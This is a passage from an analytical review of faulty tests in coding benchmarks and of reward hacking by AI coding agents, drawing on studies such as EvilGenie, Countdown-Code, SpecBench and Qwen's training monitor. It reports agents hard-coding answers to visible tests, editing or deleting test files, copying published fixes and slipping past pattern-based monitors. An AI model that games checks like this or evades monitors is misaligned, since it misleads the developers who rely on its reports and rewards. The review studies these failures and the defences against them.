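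| What counts as a wrong patch | Tasks, of 49 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack that passes (first version) | 14 | 28.6% | 18 to 42% |
| Behaves differently from the gold patch on some input | 11 | 22.4% | 13 to 36% |
| A reader also judged it a genuine hack | 8 | 16.3% | 9 to 29% |
| Behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 4 | 8.2% | 3 to 19% |

The second and third rows differ by three tasks with borderline patches. In one of them, django-11163, the issue describes a problem with how Django treats an empty list. The passing patch fixes only empty lists, while the gold patch also covers other empty collections. Whether the passing patch is wrong depends on how broadly one reads the issue.

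The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which assumes a random sample, but all 49 tasks come from two of the 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy. The uncertainty about SWE-bench Verified as a whole is therefore larger than the intervals show.

The result also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, produced an accepted patch that behaved differently from the gold patch on 57.8% of tasks when it was shown 30 lines of the gold patch, and on 32.0% when it was not. A model in training would not see those lines.

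The stronger attacker was not shown the gold patches, but 28 of its 91 passing patches reproduced them. Rajan suggests that the model either remembered the fix or arrived at the same short solution. Memory is a plausible explanation. On django-11451, for example, both passing patches in the original audit matched the gold patch, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to recite the same fix from part of a sentence in the issue.

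For R2E-Gym, Rajan tried 20 tasks and got a decisive result on 16. An attack succeeded on four of these, or 25%, with an interval of 10 to 50%. Rajan didn't keep the patches and could classify them only from the attacker's descriptions, which suggest that a wrong patch was accepted on at least two of the four tasks. If the true number of tasks with a wrong patch accepted is two of 16, the interval is 4 to 36%.

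In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues examined a much larger sample of 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym and two other training collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the gold patch. An agent wrote plausible wrong patches and scored them with the same program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), such a patch earned the full reward. A language model decided which patches were wrong, so some of them may be acceptable.

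### Do models benefit from these tasks?

An attack shows that a wrong patch can pass the tests, but models may not write such patches when they try to solve the task. In the first version of the paper, Rajan looked for evidence that they do in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions passed 14.14 percentage points more of the flagged tasks (those whose tests had accepted an attack) than of other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan took this as a sign that models benefit from weak tests.

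The large number of submissions makes this result look more precise than it is. All 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, of which 14 were flagged. If one flagged task is easier than its difficulty group suggests, so that every submission solves it when it would otherwise have failed, every submission's score on the flagged tasks rises by 1/14, or about 7 points. Two such tasks could account for the entire gap, and adding more submissions wouldn't reveal the problem. An interval based on variation between submissions leaves out this uncertainty.

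Rajan later flagged tasks at random to check how often chance alone produces such a gap. In 8% of cases, the gap was at least as large as the original. With only the verified flags, the gap fell to 7.6 points (p = 0.25). The current version no longer treats the original gap as evidence.

A selection effect also raises the scores of flagged tasks. An attacker can't flag a task whose tests reject every patch, and no submission can solve it either. Flagged tasks would therefore have higher scores even if every submission solved them honestly. The stronger attacker's flags produced a larger gap, 28.6 points, but Rajan attributes most of it to this effect. When Rajan combined three runs of the attacker and compared the flagged tasks only with similar tasks known to be passable, the flagged tasks still had higher scores (p = 0.014). This correlation doesn't show that the extra passes came from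 wrong patches.

Examining the patches that models wrote is more informative. Rajan ran 873 attempts from the training data of an open coding agent alongside the gold patches. 19.4% of the attempts behaved differently from the gold patch on a case described in the issue. Language models reviewed these differences and judged that 6.9% of all the attempts were wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. Three such reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in training data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a collection from NVIDIA. In some tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the issue got the full reward.

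These rates are well below the share of tasks whose tests accept an attack, because most patches are genuine attempts to solve the task. They are close to the roughly 7% of rewarded MBPP programs that Zhang verified as wrong. A model undergoing reinforcement learning might do worse, because training reinforces wrong patches that pass.

### The repair loop

Rajan also used language models to repair the tests of 11 tasks. One model wrote a test intended to make a particular attack fail, and a second model read the test and judged whether it would work. The second model approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

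Rajan then ran eight of the new tests. Six contained mistakes that the judge had missed, so Rajan added a gate that runs every new test on the gold patch. If the gold patch is correct, any test that fails on it must be faulty. In the next run, the model wrote 111 tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch.

| Procedure | Tasks that the judge counted as repaired, of 11 |
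|---|---|
| Judge only | 10 |
| Gate and judge, no retries (estimated) | 3 |
| Gate and judge, with retries | 9 |

The retries mattered more than the details of the procedure. With a plainer retry prompt, the loop still repaired nine tasks by the judge's count, and with one judge vote instead of three, it repaired eight.

Two of the faulty tests look right but are useless. One checks that Django's `escape()` function turns HTML codes such as `&lt;` back into characters such as `<`, but the function does the opposite. The other, for django-11451, passes the username to the login function twice, so Python reports an error before the function starts and the test fails for every patch, right or wrong. Including this second test in a reward suite would make the task useless for training.

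The test for django-11451 could not have worked because the "attack" it was supposed to block was a copy of the gold patch, and no test can reliably reject the copy and accept the original. Only eight of the 11 tasks in the repair loop had a wrong patch to block.

The nine repairs are unreliable too. The gate checked that the gold patch passed each test, but the judge still decided whether the attack would fail it. When Rajan ran the tests, only one of the seven repairs claimed in the run without the gate worked, and two of the five claimed in the run with it. Two technical failures in the pipeline during the original runs were partly to blame. Rajan now recommends running every new test on both patches and counting it only if the gold patch passes and the attack fails.

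Repair works better with these checks. A later version of the pipeline produced verified tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan had confirmed in the open agent's training data.

### Why passing the gold patch is not enough

A test that accepts the gold patch and rejects a wrong one can still reject other correct patches. The leap-year test on 1200, for example, also rejected the correct program A. Checking a test against the gold patch covers only one correct program, and the least informative one, because the test may have been written to match its peculiarities. Contest problems often come with many correct submissions to check against, but a repository task usually has only one gold patch.

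*SWE-ABS* (2026) provides evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified. Its system first looks for code that the existing tests don't reach but is related to the gold patch, and GPT-5 writes tests for it. GPT-5 then writes plausible but wrong patches, and more tests to distinguish them from correct ones. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard.

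The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.78% (the abstract gives 19.71%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. An initial set of generated tests had caught such patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unreached code raised that number to 198, and adding tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251. Tests that target particular mistakes also worked better in CodeHacker's results on contest problems.

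All the generated tests had to pass with the gold patch. When the researchers inspected them by hand, they still found tests that depended on details of the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, so 23% of the rejections come from tasks whose tests needed manual correction.

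The SWE-ABS paper reports a false negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks (53 out of 500), not of correct patches. A test tied to the gold patch might reject every other correct patch for its task or hardly any. Measuring the true rate would have required a set of patches known to be correct.

It is also uncertain how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. The researchers examined 100 and attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to various smaller errors. They had no category for correct patches, so the breakdown is only weak evidence that the tests never rejected one. In Zhang's audit of MBPP, about half of the programs that failed only the extra tests were wrong. The proportion may be higher here because the researchers corrected the tests, but it may still be below 100%.

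*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both kinds of error. For each of 619 tasks, it supplements the gold patch with a set of correct patches and a set of wrong ones. A generated test suite succeeds on a task only if it reproduces the issue, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one. This standard is much stricter than the usual check, but it covers only the patches in the two sets.

Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting what a new test may check. Each addition has to follow from the issue or from the established public behavior of the software, not from the way the gold patch works. Under this rule, they strengthened 4,909 of the 5,351 weak suites. (Most of these supplied the tasks for the training comparison described earlier.)

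For 1,233 tasks whose tests required something the issue didn't mention, Liu and colleagues rewrote the issue and left the tests unchanged. For pylint-4551, it would be enough to add a sentence saying that the function must be named `get_annotation`. Rewriting the issue is often simpler than changing the tests, and it adds no new tests that might be faulty.

### OpenAI's audits of hard tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that examined tasks models fail, whereas Rajan's audit had looked for wrong patches that pass. It covered the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

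OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Tasks, of 138 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation ("narrow") | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't mention ("wide") | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

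The pylint-4551 test that imports `get_annotation` is narrow. OpenAI's example of wide tests is sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library. The developers' change fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty, and unfair tests make tasks difficult. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The selection also tends to leave out tasks with weak tests, since models tend to pass tasks whose tests accept wrong patches. The figures from OpenAI and Rajan therefore describe different faults in largely different kinds of task, and comparing them can't show which fault is more common.

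Unfair tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1. In training, such a test would favor a rollout that recalls the name over others that solve the stated problem equally well.

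OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Both counts assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so they would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

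The audit found four main kinds of fault:

- tests that enforce details of the implementation
- descriptions that leave out requirements enforced by the tests
- tests that cover too little, so that incomplete fixes pass
- descriptions that point to the wrong behavior

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. In both reviews, most of the broken tasks had a different main fault.

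Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests account for at most 69 of these by the engineers' count. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with another kind of fault, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or remembering the original fix.

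### After a thorough repair

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) introduced a repaired version of the benchmark with 642 tasks. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed every problem that an automated audit had flagged. They checked each repair by solving the task again without seeing the existing solution (blind re-implementation). The second correct patch can reveal tests that accept only the gold patch. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, which suggests that few of the remaining tests reject correct patches.

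A high score is much weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong patches, since weak tests would raise it too. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, once without access to the tests and once with it. On 23 tasks, a patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an additional check that the gold patch passed. On another 35, a patch passed the tests but Rajan couldn't establish whether it was correct. One of the confirmed wrong patches was supposed to rewrite search queries in general, but consisted of a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another added a security option that was meant to reject unsafe arguments, but it rejected only the two used in the tests.

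## When the model games the tests: EvilGenie, Countdown-Code and Qwen's training

One of the wrong patches in Rajan's attack consisted of a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Nobody writes such a patch by misunderstanding the issue. It is an attempt to satisfy the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or gaming the tests. The leap-year program B also earns the full reward, but it is an honest attempt that leaves out the century rule.

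In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's language models, describes gaming as a special case of the false positive. The team attributes ordinary false positives to gaps in the tests, and gaming to a model that actively exploits leaked information. The difference matters in training because a model that learns a habit such as copying expected outputs can earn rewards on every task where it can read the tests.

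### What a hidden test can reveal

Suppose the model can see the three original leap-year tests and writes a program that returns True for every year except 2023. The program passes all three tests but is wrong on 303 of every 400 years, while program B is wrong on only three. If ten hidden tests use random years, the gamed program almost certainly fails at least one, while program B has about a 7% chance of failing any. Hidden tests therefore expose crude gaming easily, even if nobody designed them for it, but catching program B reliably takes a test aimed at century years.

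A failed hidden test still doesn't show whether the program games the visible tests or has an ordinary bug. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) relies on test results alone. In its 30 tasks, coding agents build large programs such as a database. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates. In one clear case of gaming, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looks up stored answers to the visible tests.

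But an agent that builds every feature honestly and fails to make them work together also produces a gap. The gap was larger for bigger programs and weaker models, and honest errors would also produce that pattern. Someone has to examine the code to tell gaming from honest errors.

### EvilGenie: hiding part of the tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) combined hidden tests with a review of the code. They gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could read, edit and run everything in its folder, including the visible tests. The researchers had hidden a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

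EvilGenie counted a submission as gaming if it contained stored answers to test cases or if the agent had changed the testing procedure to its advantage. A separate category, heuristics, covers programs that work on many inputs without solving the problem, such as one that searches thoroughly on small inputs and always answers 0 on large ones.

Five language-model judges, the held-out tests and a check for edited test files could each flag a submission as possible gaming. A person then reviewed the flagged cases, as well as heuristics that had passed every test, for a total of 27 reviews. The researchers only spot-checked the other submissions, so most of the heuristics in the table below were classified by a language model.

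For 145 of the problems, the tests were sound as far as the researchers could tell. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of submissions:

| Classification | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Gaming | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

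Of the nine submissions that the held-out tests flag (middle column), two were gaming, three were heuristics and four were honest. Three of the honest programs were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each of the four failed only one held-out test, which fits the idea that honest errors tend to be narrower. But the number of failures alone can't show whether a program is honest, because agents often combined a general algorithm with stored answers, and such programs can pass many held-out tests.

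The held-out tests missed three of the five gaming submissions, but none of the three would have earned a reward for a wrong program. Two had already failed a visible test. In the third, Gemini had edited the test script, but its program also passed the original script.

The heuristics are a more serious problem. Six of them passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. Because the held-out tests were a random part of the same suite, they had the same gaps in coverage as the visible ones. Tests from another source, such as the extra tests EvalPlus generated for MBPP, would be a more independent check.

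### Faulty tests and gaming

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct programs. For example, one problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. Many pairs are valid when the input is 1, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent is very unlikely to produce that pair unless it copies the answer.

On these nine problems, the agents gamed the tests in 9 of 27 submissions, compared with 5 of 435 on the problems with sound tests. Five of the nine gaming submissions passed only the visible tests, three passed all the tests and one failed a visible test. Some of these cases are debatable. In one, GPT-5 added special handling for a test that expected a wrong answer. Gabor and colleagues count this as gaming because the agent chose to pass the test rather than follow the problem statement.

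Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large. It suggests that invalid extra tests can encourage gaming as well as deny rewards to correct programs. If a model can see such tests or infer what they require, gaming them may be the only way to get a reward. Keeping the tests hidden makes copying harder, but a model can still be rewarded for guessing an arbitrary detail.

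### Judges that read the code

Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges more useful than held-out tests. The judge was given the problem statement and the final program, but not the tests. On the sound problems, GPT-5 identified all four gaming submissions by Codex and Claude Code and wrongly flagged one legitimate program among the 286 others. On the nine faulty problems, it missed two cases and wrongly flagged two. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge wasn't given that test, so code written to pass it could look like an honest mistake.

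The comparison is small and somewhat favors the judges. The paper reports 12 gaming submissions by these two agents, but its other counts fit 11. Judges helped choose which submissions a person reviewed, so a case that every method missed would probably not count as an error.

Judges did much worse in Zhang's study of MBPP when they had to find wrong programs written by stronger models. That task was harder because finding an honest error requires working out what the program does on unusual inputs, whereas stored test answers are often visible in the code. Gaming may also be harder to recognize in larger projects. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with deliberately wrong tests, where judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems.

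### Countdown-Code: the same result for different reasons

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. One of their examples is a program that should calculate how long a game character stays poisoned after several attacks. It uses a general calculation but mishandles overlapping attacks, which none of the visible tests include. Another program, for a different task, returns stored answers for the two visible inputs. Both programs pass the visible tests and give wrong answers on some other inputs, but only the second is gaming the tests.

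The researchers therefore used a language model, gpt-5-nano, as a monitor. They took problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, a collection of programming-interview and contest problems, and showed the models up to three tests per problem. The monitor saw the visible tests, the hidden tests and the program. It flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them.

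The models had learned to game tests on a different task, the Countdown puzzle, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In this version, the model could also edit the file that checked its answer. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. All of these solutions passed the tests, but about 1.2% did so by gaming them. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on new puzzles, using a reward based on the editable tests.

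The table shows what share of the programs that passed the visible tests the monitor classed as gaming.

| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after GRPO | LeetCodeDataset, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

Gaming carried over from the puzzles to ordinary programming, where it took the form of storing answers rather than altering the checker. Khalifa and colleagues measure the gaming rate only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails everything would otherwise appear honest. But this rate can rise even when the number of gamed passes stays the same, if training on puzzles makes the model worse at programming and so reduces the number of honest passes.

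The labels are also imperfect. Khalifa and colleagues compared the monitor with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. On HumanEval, they report a kappa of 0.71 and agreement between annotators and monitor on 75% of programs. If the only labels were gaming and not gaming, 75% agreement would allow a kappa of at most 0.53, so either the annotators used more than two labels or one of the figures is wrong.

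### Where the gaming came from

The evidence from training is stronger, because correctness is easy to compute in the Countdown puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the gamed solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gaming stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. When they left those solutions in, the same model gamed the tests in 96% of its final answers, even though the reward was equally easy to exploit in both cases.

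Filtering by test results could not have removed the gamed solutions, because they all passed. Developers who collect solutions from a stronger model face the same problem, and hidden tests help only if the model can't tamper with them.

The result resembles Zhang's finding that training mostly selected errors the model already made. But two of the eight models that went straight to GRPO without fine-tuning still learned to game the puzzle. Clean examples at the start therefore lower the risk but don't remove it.

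### Qwen's filter for mismatched tasks

The Qwen Team dealt with faulty tests and gaming separately. Its training tasks came from changes to public software projects, and each had already passed the usual check with the gold patch. To find tasks that were still unsuitable, the team used a language model as a judge. The model could explore the project, run commands and read the tests, and it assessed whether the instruction was clear and the tests matched it.

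Some mismatches were obvious. In one task, the instruction was only "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task's tests required a misspelled message, so a program that spelled it correctly would fail. In a third, the instruction described a problem with an optional software package, but the tests checked physics calculations, so they might reward a patch that doesn't solve the stated problem.

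The team compared several versions of the judge against human annotations. The version with the best balance of precision and recall on test mismatches also received worked examples and the gold patch.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100.00% | 83.12% |
| Do the tests match the instruction? | 75.93% | 87.23% |

The team's labels suggest that a positive result means a good task. If so, the second row fits small counts, with the judge accepting 54 tasks, 41 of which had matching tests, and rejecting six of the 47 good ones. Almost a quarter of the accepted tasks would then have mismatched tests. The share could be higher or lower in another collection of tasks.

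The team used an internal version of Qwen-Turbo for the training comparison. Training on filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and on SWE-bench Pro. Results on SWE-bench Verified were about the same. The paper shows training curves without stating scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The improvement may come partly from saving computation. Bad tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. Removing them leaves more attempts for tasks on which the model can earn a reward. The evaluation is also flawed, since SWE-bench Verified and Pro contain many of the faults that the filter was meant to remove from training.

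### Monitoring how the model got its pass

Even with clear instructions and matching tests, an agent can find the developers' published fix and copy it. The Qwen Team also calls this a false positive, but the copied patch can be entirely correct, in which case it would pass additional tests too. The problem is that training rewards the model for finding an answer instead of debugging the code.

The team therefore recorded each attempt in full, including commands, network access and edited files. Before introducing the monitor, it reviewed how often attempts with several kinds of suspicious behavior passed. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that altered the evaluation setup passed only 41.5% of the time. The team takes this low rate as a sign that earlier security measures had made tampering less effective.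 Another possible explanation is that agents tamper mostly when they are stuck on hard tasks.

During training, the monitor compared each attempt with a list of high-risk patterns and lowered the reward when it found a match. Periodically, a language-model reviewer examined new attempts, especially those that had passed or triggered the monitor, and recurring shortcuts were added to the list.

The team compared reinforcement learning of Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor. It counted a pass as "hacked" if the attempt triggered the monitor and as "clean" otherwise. The third column shows the ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the hacked and clean rates.

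| Benchmark | Training | All passes | Hacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Without monitor | 77.84% | 41.35% | 36.49% |
| SWE-bench Verified | With monitor | 65.68% | 0.70% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 74.49% | 23.76% | 50.73% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | With monitor | 67.17% | 0.84% | 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Without monitor | 54.04% | 20.61% | 33.43% |
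| SWE-bench Pro | With monitor | 50.40% | 0.13% | 50.27% |
| Average | Without monitor | 68.79% | 28.57% | 40.22% |
| Average | With monitor | 61.09% | 0.56% | 60.53% |

On all three benchmarks, the ordinary pass rate was higher without the monitor. Developers who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that relied more on shortcuts.

The labels are the main weakness of this comparison. They came from the monitor, and the team reports no human check of them. Training also penalized whatever the monitor detected, so a low hacked rate afterwards is expected. That rate shows that the model learned to avoid the listed patterns, but not whether it found other hacks.

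The rise in clean passes doesn't directly measure a gain in ability either. An attempt that looked up the fix counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task unaided. If the model trained without the monitor could have honestly solved 71% of the tasks it passed by hacking, the two models would be equally capable. Evaluating both with the shortcuts blocked would show more clearly whether their abilities differ. The gap in clean passes also depends on when training stops, because the clean rate fell sharply late in the run without the monitor.

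### Penalties with a separate measure of correctness

Countdown-Code provides some of the missing evidence because it could check every answer, even when the model had edited the tests. It lowered the reward for a gamed pass from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. Gaming fell below 20%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. Instructions not to edit the tests also suppressed gaming, but the strictest version reduced correct answers to zero.

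GRPO's normalization helps explain why even a small penalty can work. Suppose one of eight rollouts solves the puzzle and seven game the tests for a reward of 0.75. The rollout that solves it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each gamed one gets −0.38, the same as if gaming had earned nothing. But if four rollouts game the tests and four fail, each gamed rollout gets +1, whether its reward is 0.75 or 0.25. A partial penalty therefore discourages gaming only when the model sometimes solves the task without it.

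Increasing the penalty also reduced gaming on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of gaming fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. These results make it more plausible that Qwen's monitor changed the model's behavior usefully. However, the puzzle is a much easier case to check, because comparing the files before and after an attempt reveals all the tampering, while shortcuts in a software project are harder to list.

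### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward can remain effective as models become more capable, and that developers must keep updating their checks. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no automatic check can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find the remaining errors in a particular reward suite.

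Training can find ways to game the tests in some settings. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of the ten runs in one set ended with a pass rate of at least 90% on the visible tests but only 1.7% on all tests. Honest errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large. For Zhang's small models, by contrast, false positives made up about the same share of rewards throughout training.

These results are compatible because the models had different opportunities to game the tests. Zhang's models wrote short functions, and exploiting a gap in MBPP's tests usually helped on only one task. Qwen's agents could search for information, inspect a project's history and change files, so one shortcut could work on many tasks. Qwen's agents were also more capable, and comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered more.

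Comparisons between finished models don't show gaming increasing steadily with capability. In EvilGenie, the Anthropic reasoning models that solved more problems gamed less, and there was no clear trend over time across all developers. Gabor and colleagues note that gaming may have moved to problems harder than those in their benchmark. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but this may be because they made fewer honest errors. Neither benchmark shows what would happen if those models were trained further on the same tests.

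The Qwen Team's experiment supports the narrower conclusion that one reward based on final test results became misleading while training one model with access to shortcuts. In the other run, the team added a monitor and updated it throughout, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of updating. Testing whether the updates are necessary would require a third run with the monitor's original list of patterns left unchanged, and a measure of gaming that doesn't come from the monitor.
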